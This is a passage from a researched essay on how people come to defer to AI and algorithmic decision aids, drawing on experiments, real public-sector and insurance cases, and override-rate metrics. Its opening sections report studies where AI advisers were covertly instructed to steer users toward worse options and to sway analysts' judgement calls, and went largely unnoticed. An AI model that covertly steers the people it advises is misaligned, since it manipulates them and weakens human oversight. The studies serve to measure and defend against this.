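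AI advisers can also be instructed to give bad advice. In September 2026, Sabour, Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which 233 people faced everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. Each choice had four options, and the researchers had made one of them the best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one had the same instruction plus established techniques of influence. The two misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold.

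Participants' approval hardly reflected this. In the financial choices, 86.8% of them called the adviser with only the hidden instruction helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional choices, they found the adviser working against them almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one, at 86.5% and 87.2%. Because the experiment varied the adviser's aim and measured preferences rather than effort, it provides little evidence about whether people judge less as a system improves. But it gives some reason to doubt that users would notice on their own if a helpful system began to steer them badly.

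All these experiments included options that the researchers could call wrong. The question about the mother's excuse has no such option, so researchers need a different method to test deference on questions like hers.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

When Anthropic published the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues on 27 October 2026, it said that experts who work with an AI agent are usually assumed to make the important decisions themselves. The researchers asked 50 people with experience in causal inference (estimating what effect a programme had) to analyse data about a fictional farming co-operative. The co-operative offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts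 worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

Each analyst made four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options that the researchers considered defensible for each decision. The choices could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to determine whether it passed the board's threshold. For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the matter at the right moment and make the strongest case for that option that the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

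The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the results for each analytical decision.

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
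| How to compare farms | Changes since enrolment, or current levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

Overall, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip had picked that side, so without any influence they would have agreed with the agent about half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83 points).

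KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and analysts often did not ask. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

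Forming a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against being swayed by the agent. In 38 cases, analysts had stated a preference before the agent did. They changed sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's objections on two of the decisions. The sample of 38 cases is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to form a view early.

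The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). The researchers think analysts had little left to decide by then, because the estimate either passed the board's threshold or did not.

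However, the agent had already helped to produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A pattern found in so few recommendations may be weaker in a new group of analysts. But it shows how a person can make the final choice freely and still have little effect on the result. The officer is in the same position if she thinks carefully about a case after the program has selected the facts.

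### Persuaded, or going along

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Average confidence in the recommendation was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions, and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

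The 15% figure doesn't prove that the analysts had forgotten the agent's part or wanted to hide it. On the questionnaire, they had to give their reasons but not say where those reasons came from, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give that argument. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

The trial doesn't show that the analysts stopped thinking. The agent made honest arguments for defensible options, and a person who weighs a good argument and accepts it is using her judgement. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But even if an analyst weighed every argument she heard, the coin decided which arguments those were, and for most decisions she would apparently have chosen the opposite if it had landed the other way. This is a milder failure than signing unread files, but reading more carefully might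 not fix it.

### How far to trust the result

Every analyst worked with the same model, and the coin flips changed only its preferences. The trial therefore shows that analysts deferred strongly to one capable agent, but not that they would defer more to a better one.

The hidden instructions may also have made the agent push its choices harder than an ordinary one would. But even when the researchers assigned it no preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, as KIberblick reports. In everyday use, the agent would therefore push many analysts in the same direction, whereas the coin flips in the trial pushed them in different directions. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, relays the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

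The study was also limited to one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and an agronomist might have had firmer views on whether to measure yield by the hectare. Just under a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Scientists register such plans in advance so that they can't choose a method after seeing which one gives the most striking result. The late registration gives little reason to doubt the 72-point effect, which would be difficult to produce by choosing a convenient method, but it gives more reason for caution about smaller effects, such as the one on the final recommendation.

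Anthropic makes the agent it tested, and all three researchers belonged to the company or its fellowship programme. The main finding is awkward for a business that sells AI agents to professionals, so the company's interests are less likely to explain it. The trial also included a comparison that is much more flattering to the product, but that comparison has a weaker design.

Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without the agent. Blind reviewers found serious errors of method or code in 6 of their 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in errors, but because the analysts chose whether to use the agent, those who declined it may have differed in skill or motivation. If the comparison is even roughly right, the agent reduced errors and saved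 time while largely settling the analysts' judgement calls for them, so a manager who tracked only errors and hours would have seen only the improvement.

### Work without the AI after months with it

An hour-long experiment cannot show whether people lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used data from about six months. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight growths at the end of 2021. The doctors still did some procedures without AI after it was introduced. They compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, and found that doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in the later period.

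Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of procedures. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be fairly minor or serious. The doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This observational study did not randomly assign clinics to adopt the AI. Besides the differences between the patients before and after, other changes in those months, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed to the decline. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI, which would have helped to rule out those other changes. One comparison at four centres is also too little to establish how common such a decline is. The study needs repeating elsewhere, with a comparison group followed over the same months.

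Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months seems a short time for an expert to forget what a growth looks like. They might have got used to waiting for the software to highlight possible growths, and looked less actively when it was off. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, even though lost skill would need retraining and a changed habit might respond to a reminder.

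Judging first did not improve accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' trial. Citing the colonoscopy study, they suggest that it may still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take more time per case. Their trial was too short to test the effect on skills.

### People who override the machine

Good systems often fail to improve people's work because people reject their advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. They frequently overrode the tool when it was confident. According to the article, this was because they did not know when to defer to it and when to rely on themselves.

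*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found similar resistance. Five cardiologists checked heart ultrasounds for a severely narrowed valve, with and without an AI's guidance, and none consistently accepted its recommendations. Those who accepted more of them generally improved more, and the improvement was statistically significant for two of the five. Their pooled accuracy rose only from 0.865 to 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

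Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms, even ones that outperform people. In the experiments that made the term well known, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, *Algorithm Aversion*) let people bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

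That result fits the argument about improving systems, although it appears to contradict automation bias. If people turn away from a system because they have seen it fail, they have less reason to turn away from one that seldom fails. In the benefits program's first year, the officer noticed a mistake most days, and she may have distrusted the program more than it deserved. By the third year, that reason for distrust had almost disappeared.

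The radiologists fit this pattern less well, because they overrode a tool that was better than most of them. Their behaviour is the best evidence here that good performance alone doesn't make people defer. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, since a doctor who rejects a correct prediction may have studied the scan closely or may simply prefer her own opinion, and the patient gets the wrong diagnosis in both cases.

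### When people defer and when they resist

Expertise seems likely to help people resist a persuasive system. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company sets for job applicants. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result.

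In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. Both studies are small, and 50 analysts may be too few to reveal a moderate benefit of experience. The type of question may also explain the difference. An expert can recognise an invalid solution by finding the mistake in it, but both ways of measuring the farms' productivity were valid, so an analyst looking for mistakes had no reason to question either one. If so, an experienced benefits officer would be good at spotting a payslip counted twice, but her experience would do less to stop an AI from influencing her judgement of the mother's excuse.

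Mistakes also encourage resistance, but only when people can recognise them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare the model's forecasts with what had happened. The heart-sound participants had only their own hearing to go by, and when they disagreed with an AI they believed to be 96% accurate, many concluded that they themselves were wrong. People's confidence therefore seems to matter as well as their skill. This may partly explain why the radiologists, who were doing their usual work, behaved so differently from a group in which nearly half had no professional experience.

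The form of the advice may matter too. The radiologists and cardiologists received predictions about an image they could examine themselves. The analysts received arguments, in conversation, from an agent that was also doing much of their work and that usually gave its view before they had formed their own. People may find an argument harder to dismiss than a number. But none of these experiments compared the two directly, and the experiments differ in many other ways, including the profession, the task and the kind of AI. Decision aids are increasingly conversational, so the older evidence of resistance may not apply to them.

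Workload has better experimental support because Parasuraman and colleagues varied it while keeping the automation the same. Their volunteers could supervise a steady system when they had no other task. So an officer with ten files a day might keep catching a good program's mistakes for years, while a colleague using the same program on forty files a day would miss most of them.

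## Cases in which a decision aid came to make the decision

Researchers can vary the quality of a decision aid while keeping the workload fixed, but real offices rarely keep it fixed. They often buy an aid so that the same staff can handle more cases, and the heavier caseload puts pressure on staff to follow it. A real case can therefore show that an aid came to make the decisions without showing that people deferred to it because it was good.

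The model of when checking is worthwhile helps to separate the two causes of the shift. The benefits officer may stop checking because the program has become more accurate, or because checking or disagreeing has become more burdensome for her, which can happen even if the program has not improved.

The two causes need different remedies. An office can undo a cost-driven shift by hiring staff or changing a form, but a shift driven by the program's performance would tend to grow with each new version.

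### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to measure how employable people were and to decide which job programmes they could join, as the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska describe in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* Staff interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the program used the answers to calculate a score, which placed the person in one of three profiles.

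The interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. Profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%. If a man told the clerk that he could not take a job because his father was dying, the clerk would have had to pick the nearest of the 22 answers, and anything that answer left out could not affect the man's profile.

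Staff reportedly changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, and a jobseeker who disagreed with a profile had little recourse. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the same sociologists write that profiling blurred the criteria for getting help, excluded many people from the programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Without appeals, the job centres also lost one of the few ways an office learns of its mistakes.

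The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, documented the system with statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and for legislation instead of internal regulations to set the rules. Poland's labour offices stopped using the system in 2019.

Improvement probably doesn't explain this case, because the profile determined the available help from the start, before staff could have learned from experience whether the program sorted people well. Governments adopt such systems partly because they promise cheaper and more efficient administration, as GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) points out. Poland openly gave the program the job of rationing help and left staff to run the interview.

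### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

VioGén, which Spain launched in 2007, estimates how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. It has registered more than 3 million cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. After a woman reports a man to the police, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The program adds up the preset weights of the answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme".

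The level determines what protection the police provide. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

The program's risk level is officially only a recommendation. Officers may raise it if they think a woman is in greater danger, but they kept it unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes that the system decides which protection each woman gets. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

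The 95% figure may not describe what officers do now, because AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. Both organisations mention only a power to raise the score. If officers cannot lower it, the 95% includes those who think a level is too high but have to keep it. Officers also supply the answers, so one who is worried about a woman might get a higher level by marking a doubtful indicator as present, without overriding the program. A low override rate by itself can't show whether officers considered each case and agreed.

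But the questionnaire gives officers limited room for judgement. More than 80% of the women whom Eticas interviewed reported problems with it, and women often answer it in a state of shock. Eticas also found that the program gave too little weight to psychological violence. An officer could mark every indicator correctly and still get a low risk level for a woman whose husband had terrorised her for years without hitting her, and only an override would have corrected it.

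According to Eticas, 71 of the women murdered between 2003 and 2021 had reported the man who killed them but had not received a risk level that brings police protection. Some of these murders may have happened before VioGén existed, and the count can't show how many an attentive officer would have prevented.

From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free and confidential audit of VioGén. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, so in 2021 Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation began to reverse-engineer the system from outside. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it uses a "simple algorithm" which gives more weight to factors that studies link more closely to reoffending. He declined to disclose the formula. As of August 2024, the government still refused an outside audit and had not released comprehensive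 data on how well VioGén worked, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

Without such data, it is hard to say why officers kept the scores. They may have learned to trust the program from their own cases, but published results could not have given them that trust. Eticas claims that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as its funding allows, though an outside audit is weak evidence for this. Even if the claim is true, it would explain why the scores are low but not why officers keep them.

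### Two American insurers

Cost pressure is much better documented in American health insurance. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide public health cover, mostly to older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that compares a new patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before, by Potter's account, an algorithm determined that he was done. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action. Potter, a former insurance executive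 and now a prominent critic of the industry, relies on the complaint and earlier journalism.

According to *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, by the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026), the plaintiffs point to plan documents which stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. But NaviHealth's internal documents, which the health news site STAT reported on in 2023, required staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. Employees who missed this target risked discipline, regardless of what the patient's doctor said.

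One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no discretion. If it averaged the target over many patients, an employee could give one patient extra days, but an employee who kept doing so would have had to shorten other patients' stays to meet the target.

The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% covers only denials that were appealed, so it isn't the overall error rate, though people have since quoted it as a "90% error rate". Out of 10,000 patients, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won, and there is no appeal result for the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far lower. Appeals against Medicare Advantage plans often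 succeed in general. Potter reports that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. But if so few of naviHealth's patients appealed, the company had little chance to learn from appeals which decisions were wrong.

UnitedHealth is contesting the case. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the company had broken the terms of its own plans, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The company's promises about who makes coverage decisions are therefore central to the case.

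On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents about how it uses AI to process claims, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. They include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records could show whether the target was part of the tool's intended use or a distortion of it.

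UnitedHealth later sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. It said it had not understood the plaintiffs' theory of damages well enough to raise this defence sooner. In August 2026, the plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, so a verdict on the allegations is at least a year away.

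Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over its PxDx system. Cigna's doctors formally deny the claims, but according to the complaint, PxDx let them do so in batches at about one claim a second, which is too fast to consider a patient's circumstances. If the allegation is true, the only judgement in these cases came from whoever decided which claims the system would put in a batch. The lawsuit began in July 2023, and *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists it among the year's important cases. According to Potter, Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026. Humana, which also used nH Predict, is defending a class action much like the one against UnitedHealth.

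Staff could follow either program even if it was inaccurate. An employee who risks discipline for departing from a projection has a reason to accept it, and so does a doctor who can clear a whole batch at once. If the plaintiffs are right about how often the denials were wrong, staff deferred to a program that performed badly.

### A Home Office tool that asks for reasons only when staff disagree

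The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, a campaign group needed a year of freedom-of-information requests and complaints to the regulator to obtain these materials.

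Formally, a member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it. The Home Office told the ICO, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. But officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. They also have more time to change their minds after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one.

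Privacy International asks what would stop officials with "punishing targets" and a backlog from rubber-stamping recommendations. The Home Office's reply does not rule this out, because a ministry that sets no target for acceptances can still set one for completed cases, and accepting a recommendation is the quicker way to complete a case. The benefits office is similar, since staff there can agree with one click but have to write a paragraph to disagree.

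However, an incentive to accept recommendations doesn't prove that officials responded to it. In its complaint to the ICO about IPIC, Privacy International reported that lawyers for migrants say officials sometimes accept the tool's recommendations without giving reasons. The form doesn't require reasons for accepting, so some of those officials may have thought carefully and written nothing down. The Home Office could measure how strongly the form affects decisions by requiring some teams to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting, then comparing their rejection rates with those of other teams.

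IPIC can also settle part of a case before an official sees it. According to the Home Office, business rules select which records might need action, managers can narrow the selection to suit their priorities, and the tool ranks the results by priority. An official could judge every recommended case carefully and still have no say in whose case came up. If the rule that selected a person used a wrong immigration status, the official would have to notice the mistake after the tool had suggested what to do. Privacy International reports thousands of cases in which Home Office records had the wrong name, photograph or status.

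The Home Office refused to say exactly which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, saying that migrants could use this information to game the system. Privacy International argues in a 94-page complaint that the ministry's use of IPIC and a second tool breaches privacy law. The regulator could ban the ministry from using the tools unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly.

Improvement probably has little to do with this case either. The Home Office says IPIC "is not trained", meaning that it applies rules people wrote and does not learn from its cases. Managers may refine those rules over the years, but the form would favour acceptance even if their changes made the rules worse.

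### Programmers and AI researchers

Software and AI research offer a better test of whether improving AI shifts judgement away from people, because the systems used there have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

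In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, choices about method largely determined what the analysts recommended. An agent that makes most such choices can therefore settle some of the value judgements too, even if this division of work sounds like assistance.

The study also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. Experts may give clearer and broader instructions, and they may also trust the agent more and interrupt it less. More work per instruction means a person has to steer less often, but it doesn't show how carefully she reads the result. The finding also compares people with different expertise, so it can't show whether the same person checks less as she gets used to an agent or as the agent improves.

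More than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude involved someone delegating a consequential task, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). But someone can delegate a consequential task and still examine every line of the result.

Anthropic has described a much larger shift in its own research. It writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models of who led the work.

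Claude has also been getting better at choosing the next step in research, which is often a judgement call. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article presents this both as Claude matching the human's judgement and as a test of whether it could pick a better step than the human. These are different results, because a model that always agreed with the researchers could never improve on their choices.

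Better model performance is a likely cause of the rise from under 1% to 26%, since Anthropic's researchers could not have let a model lead work it was unable to do. Time pressure probably contributed too. Delegation speeds up the company's work, and The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck. A lab in that position has a reason to review less even if its models stop improving.

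This case also differs from the benefits office because Anthropic chose to delegate the work and published the figure itself, so nobody had to expose it. The figure doesn't show how individual supervisors reviewed Claude's work. One may have questioned each of Claude's choices, while another may have approved a week of research after reading the summary.

### Call workers who overruled the score

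Staff do not always defer to a decision aid, even when a rule makes it harder to disagree. In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began to use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Call workers there decide whether the county should investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. The tool combines records about the family, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal justice data, into a score from 1 to 20.

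If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or higher, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A call worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what workers did when the score was wrong. A technical fault had given the tool some incorrect inputs, such as zeros in place of the recorded values. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with those workers had seen. They excluded cases in which workers had no discretion, such as reports of sexual abuse.

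Workers decided to investigate 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correctly labelled cases must have been above 66%.

The call workers were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems and were not merely ignoring the tool.

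They did use the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county already investigated as many as it could afford. The tool therefore changed which families received a visit more than how many did.

The results show only partial success for human review. Workers still decided to investigate 57% of the cases with a mistaken label, and an unnecessary investigation can harm a family. But "mistaken" here means only that the tool would have given a lower score with the right inputs. A worker may have heard something on the telephone that justified an investigation anyway, so the 57% may include correct decisions as well as missed errors.

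The call workers corrected for many of the wrong scores, apparently without realising that the tool had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. But the same display might also have persuaded them to stop looking at the original records, which would have made the low scores harder to catch.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers may have done well because they could still see the correct information in the county's records, had time to look at it, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations because they analysed past decisions and could not change the conditions. They praised the county for being open about the fault, which made the study possible.

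The study is good evidence that a decision aid does not always take over. Call workers had to ask a supervisor if they disagreed with the tool, an obstacle much like having to write an explanation at the Home Office, yet they declined to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory. So a small obstacle doesn't guarantee deference, at least among experienced staff with time to read. But the data end in December 2017, 17 months after the tool arrived. They can't show what new staff who had never worked without a score would do, or what the same workers would do after ten years with a better tool.

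### Which cases point to performance

| Case | Who formally decides | Pressure to accept | Evidence that better performance caused a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish profiling | Job-centre staff | The profile determined the available help, and jobseekers could not appeal | None |
| VioGén | Police officers | Unclear | None: the 95% shows no change over time |
| nH Predict | Clinicians | Staff had to stay within 1% of the projection or risk discipline | None |
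| PxDx | Doctors | They could deny claims in batches, according to the complaint | None |
| IPIC | Home Office staff | Only rejections need an explanation | None |
| Claude at Anthropic | Supervising staff | Delegation speeds up research | Some: Claude led more work as models improved |
| Allegheny tool | Call workers | Rejecting a mandatory label needs a supervisor's approval | None: staff kept using their own judgement |

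The nH Predict case most directly supports the claim that staff deferred to a program because overriding it was difficult or risky for them. Staff could be disciplined for missing a target, which gave them a reason to follow the program whether or not they trusted it. The PxDx case would support the claim about as strongly if the plaintiffs prove their allegations. The evidence on IPIC shows that the paperwork favours acceptance of the program's result, but not how much it changed decisions. In Poland, the government's own rules gave the program its power, so the case is weak evidence of how staff come to defer. In the VioGén case, staff may have deferred because overriding the program was difficult or because they trusted it.

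To show that a program's improvement led staff to leave the judgement to it, an investigator would have to compare the same staff before and after the improvement, with the same caseload and forms. None of the public-sector or insurance cases offers that comparison. Anthropic's figures cover a period of rapid improvement, but they measure how much work Claude led, not how closely people checked that work. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is therefore more direct evidence than any of these cases.

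The programs' good performance may have played a part that these cases can't reveal. Managers may, for instance, have set stricter targets because a program had done well. Cases also reach reporters and courts mainly through people harmed by a decision. A program that is usually right harms fewer people, so the public cases probably overrepresent bad programs and crude targets. If a good program gradually took over the decisions in a well-staffed benefits office, there might be few appeals, no leaked target and no lawsuit.

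## How an organisation can measure the shift

A well-staffed office with a good program has to check for itself whether its officers have stopped deciding, rather than wait for reporters or courts to find out. Most offices already have signed decisions, staff surveys and a count of rejected recommendations, but these can't show whether the officers or the program make the decisions.

### Signatures and self-reports

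A signature shows that an officer confirmed a decision, but not that she read the file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision process does not alone ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of programming with AI agents, makes a similar point about approval records. It proposes that people record the alternatives and their own reasons before they accept an agent's recommendation, though it did not test this. An officer who had already seen the recommendation could still write reasons to fit it.

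Staff surveys can miss an influence that people haven't noticed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

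Asking whether a tool is helpful works no better. In the experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, most people called even the misaligned advisers helpful. Surveys can be useful for things staff do know, such as whether they have time to open their files. The office can compare the answers with its access log.

### A year in figures

The override rate is the share of recommendations that people reject or change. Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 recommendations in a year, each on a question with one right and one wrong answer. The program gets 300 wrong. The officers override 60 recommendations, and 45 of those overrides are correct.

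| | Officer accepted | Officer overrode | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation was right | 9,685 | 15 | 9,700 |
| Recommendation was wrong | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Total | 9,940 | 60 | 10,000 |

The override rate is 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6%. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people correct, is 45 ÷ 300, or 15%. The officers let 255 errors through and introduced 15 of their own, so 270 decisions ended up wrong. If they had signed everything unread, 300 would have been wrong, so a year of human review reduced the number of wrong decisions by a tenth.

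An office with a better program could have the same override rate but a very different catch rate. If its program made only 50 errors, and its officers caught 45 of them but also wrongly overrode 15 correct decisions, the catch rate would be 90% and 20 decisions would end up wrong. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. The rate depends on three things:

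override rate = e·k + (1 − e)·f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, k is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct recommendations that officers overturn. In the example, f is 15 ÷ 9,700, or about 0.15%. Suppose that in the program's first year 8% of its recommendations were wrong, the officers caught 60% of those, and f was the same. The override rate was then about 4.9%. With today's program and the old catch rate, it would be about 2%. The fall from 4.9% to 2% is what the office should expect from better software, but the further fall to 0.6% comes from the officers.

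The catch rate alone can also mislead, because an officer who overrode every recommendation would catch all 300 errors but also overturn 9,700 correct recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, like telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen. Researchers score such tasks by false alarms as well as hits, so an office should report f next to the catch rate.

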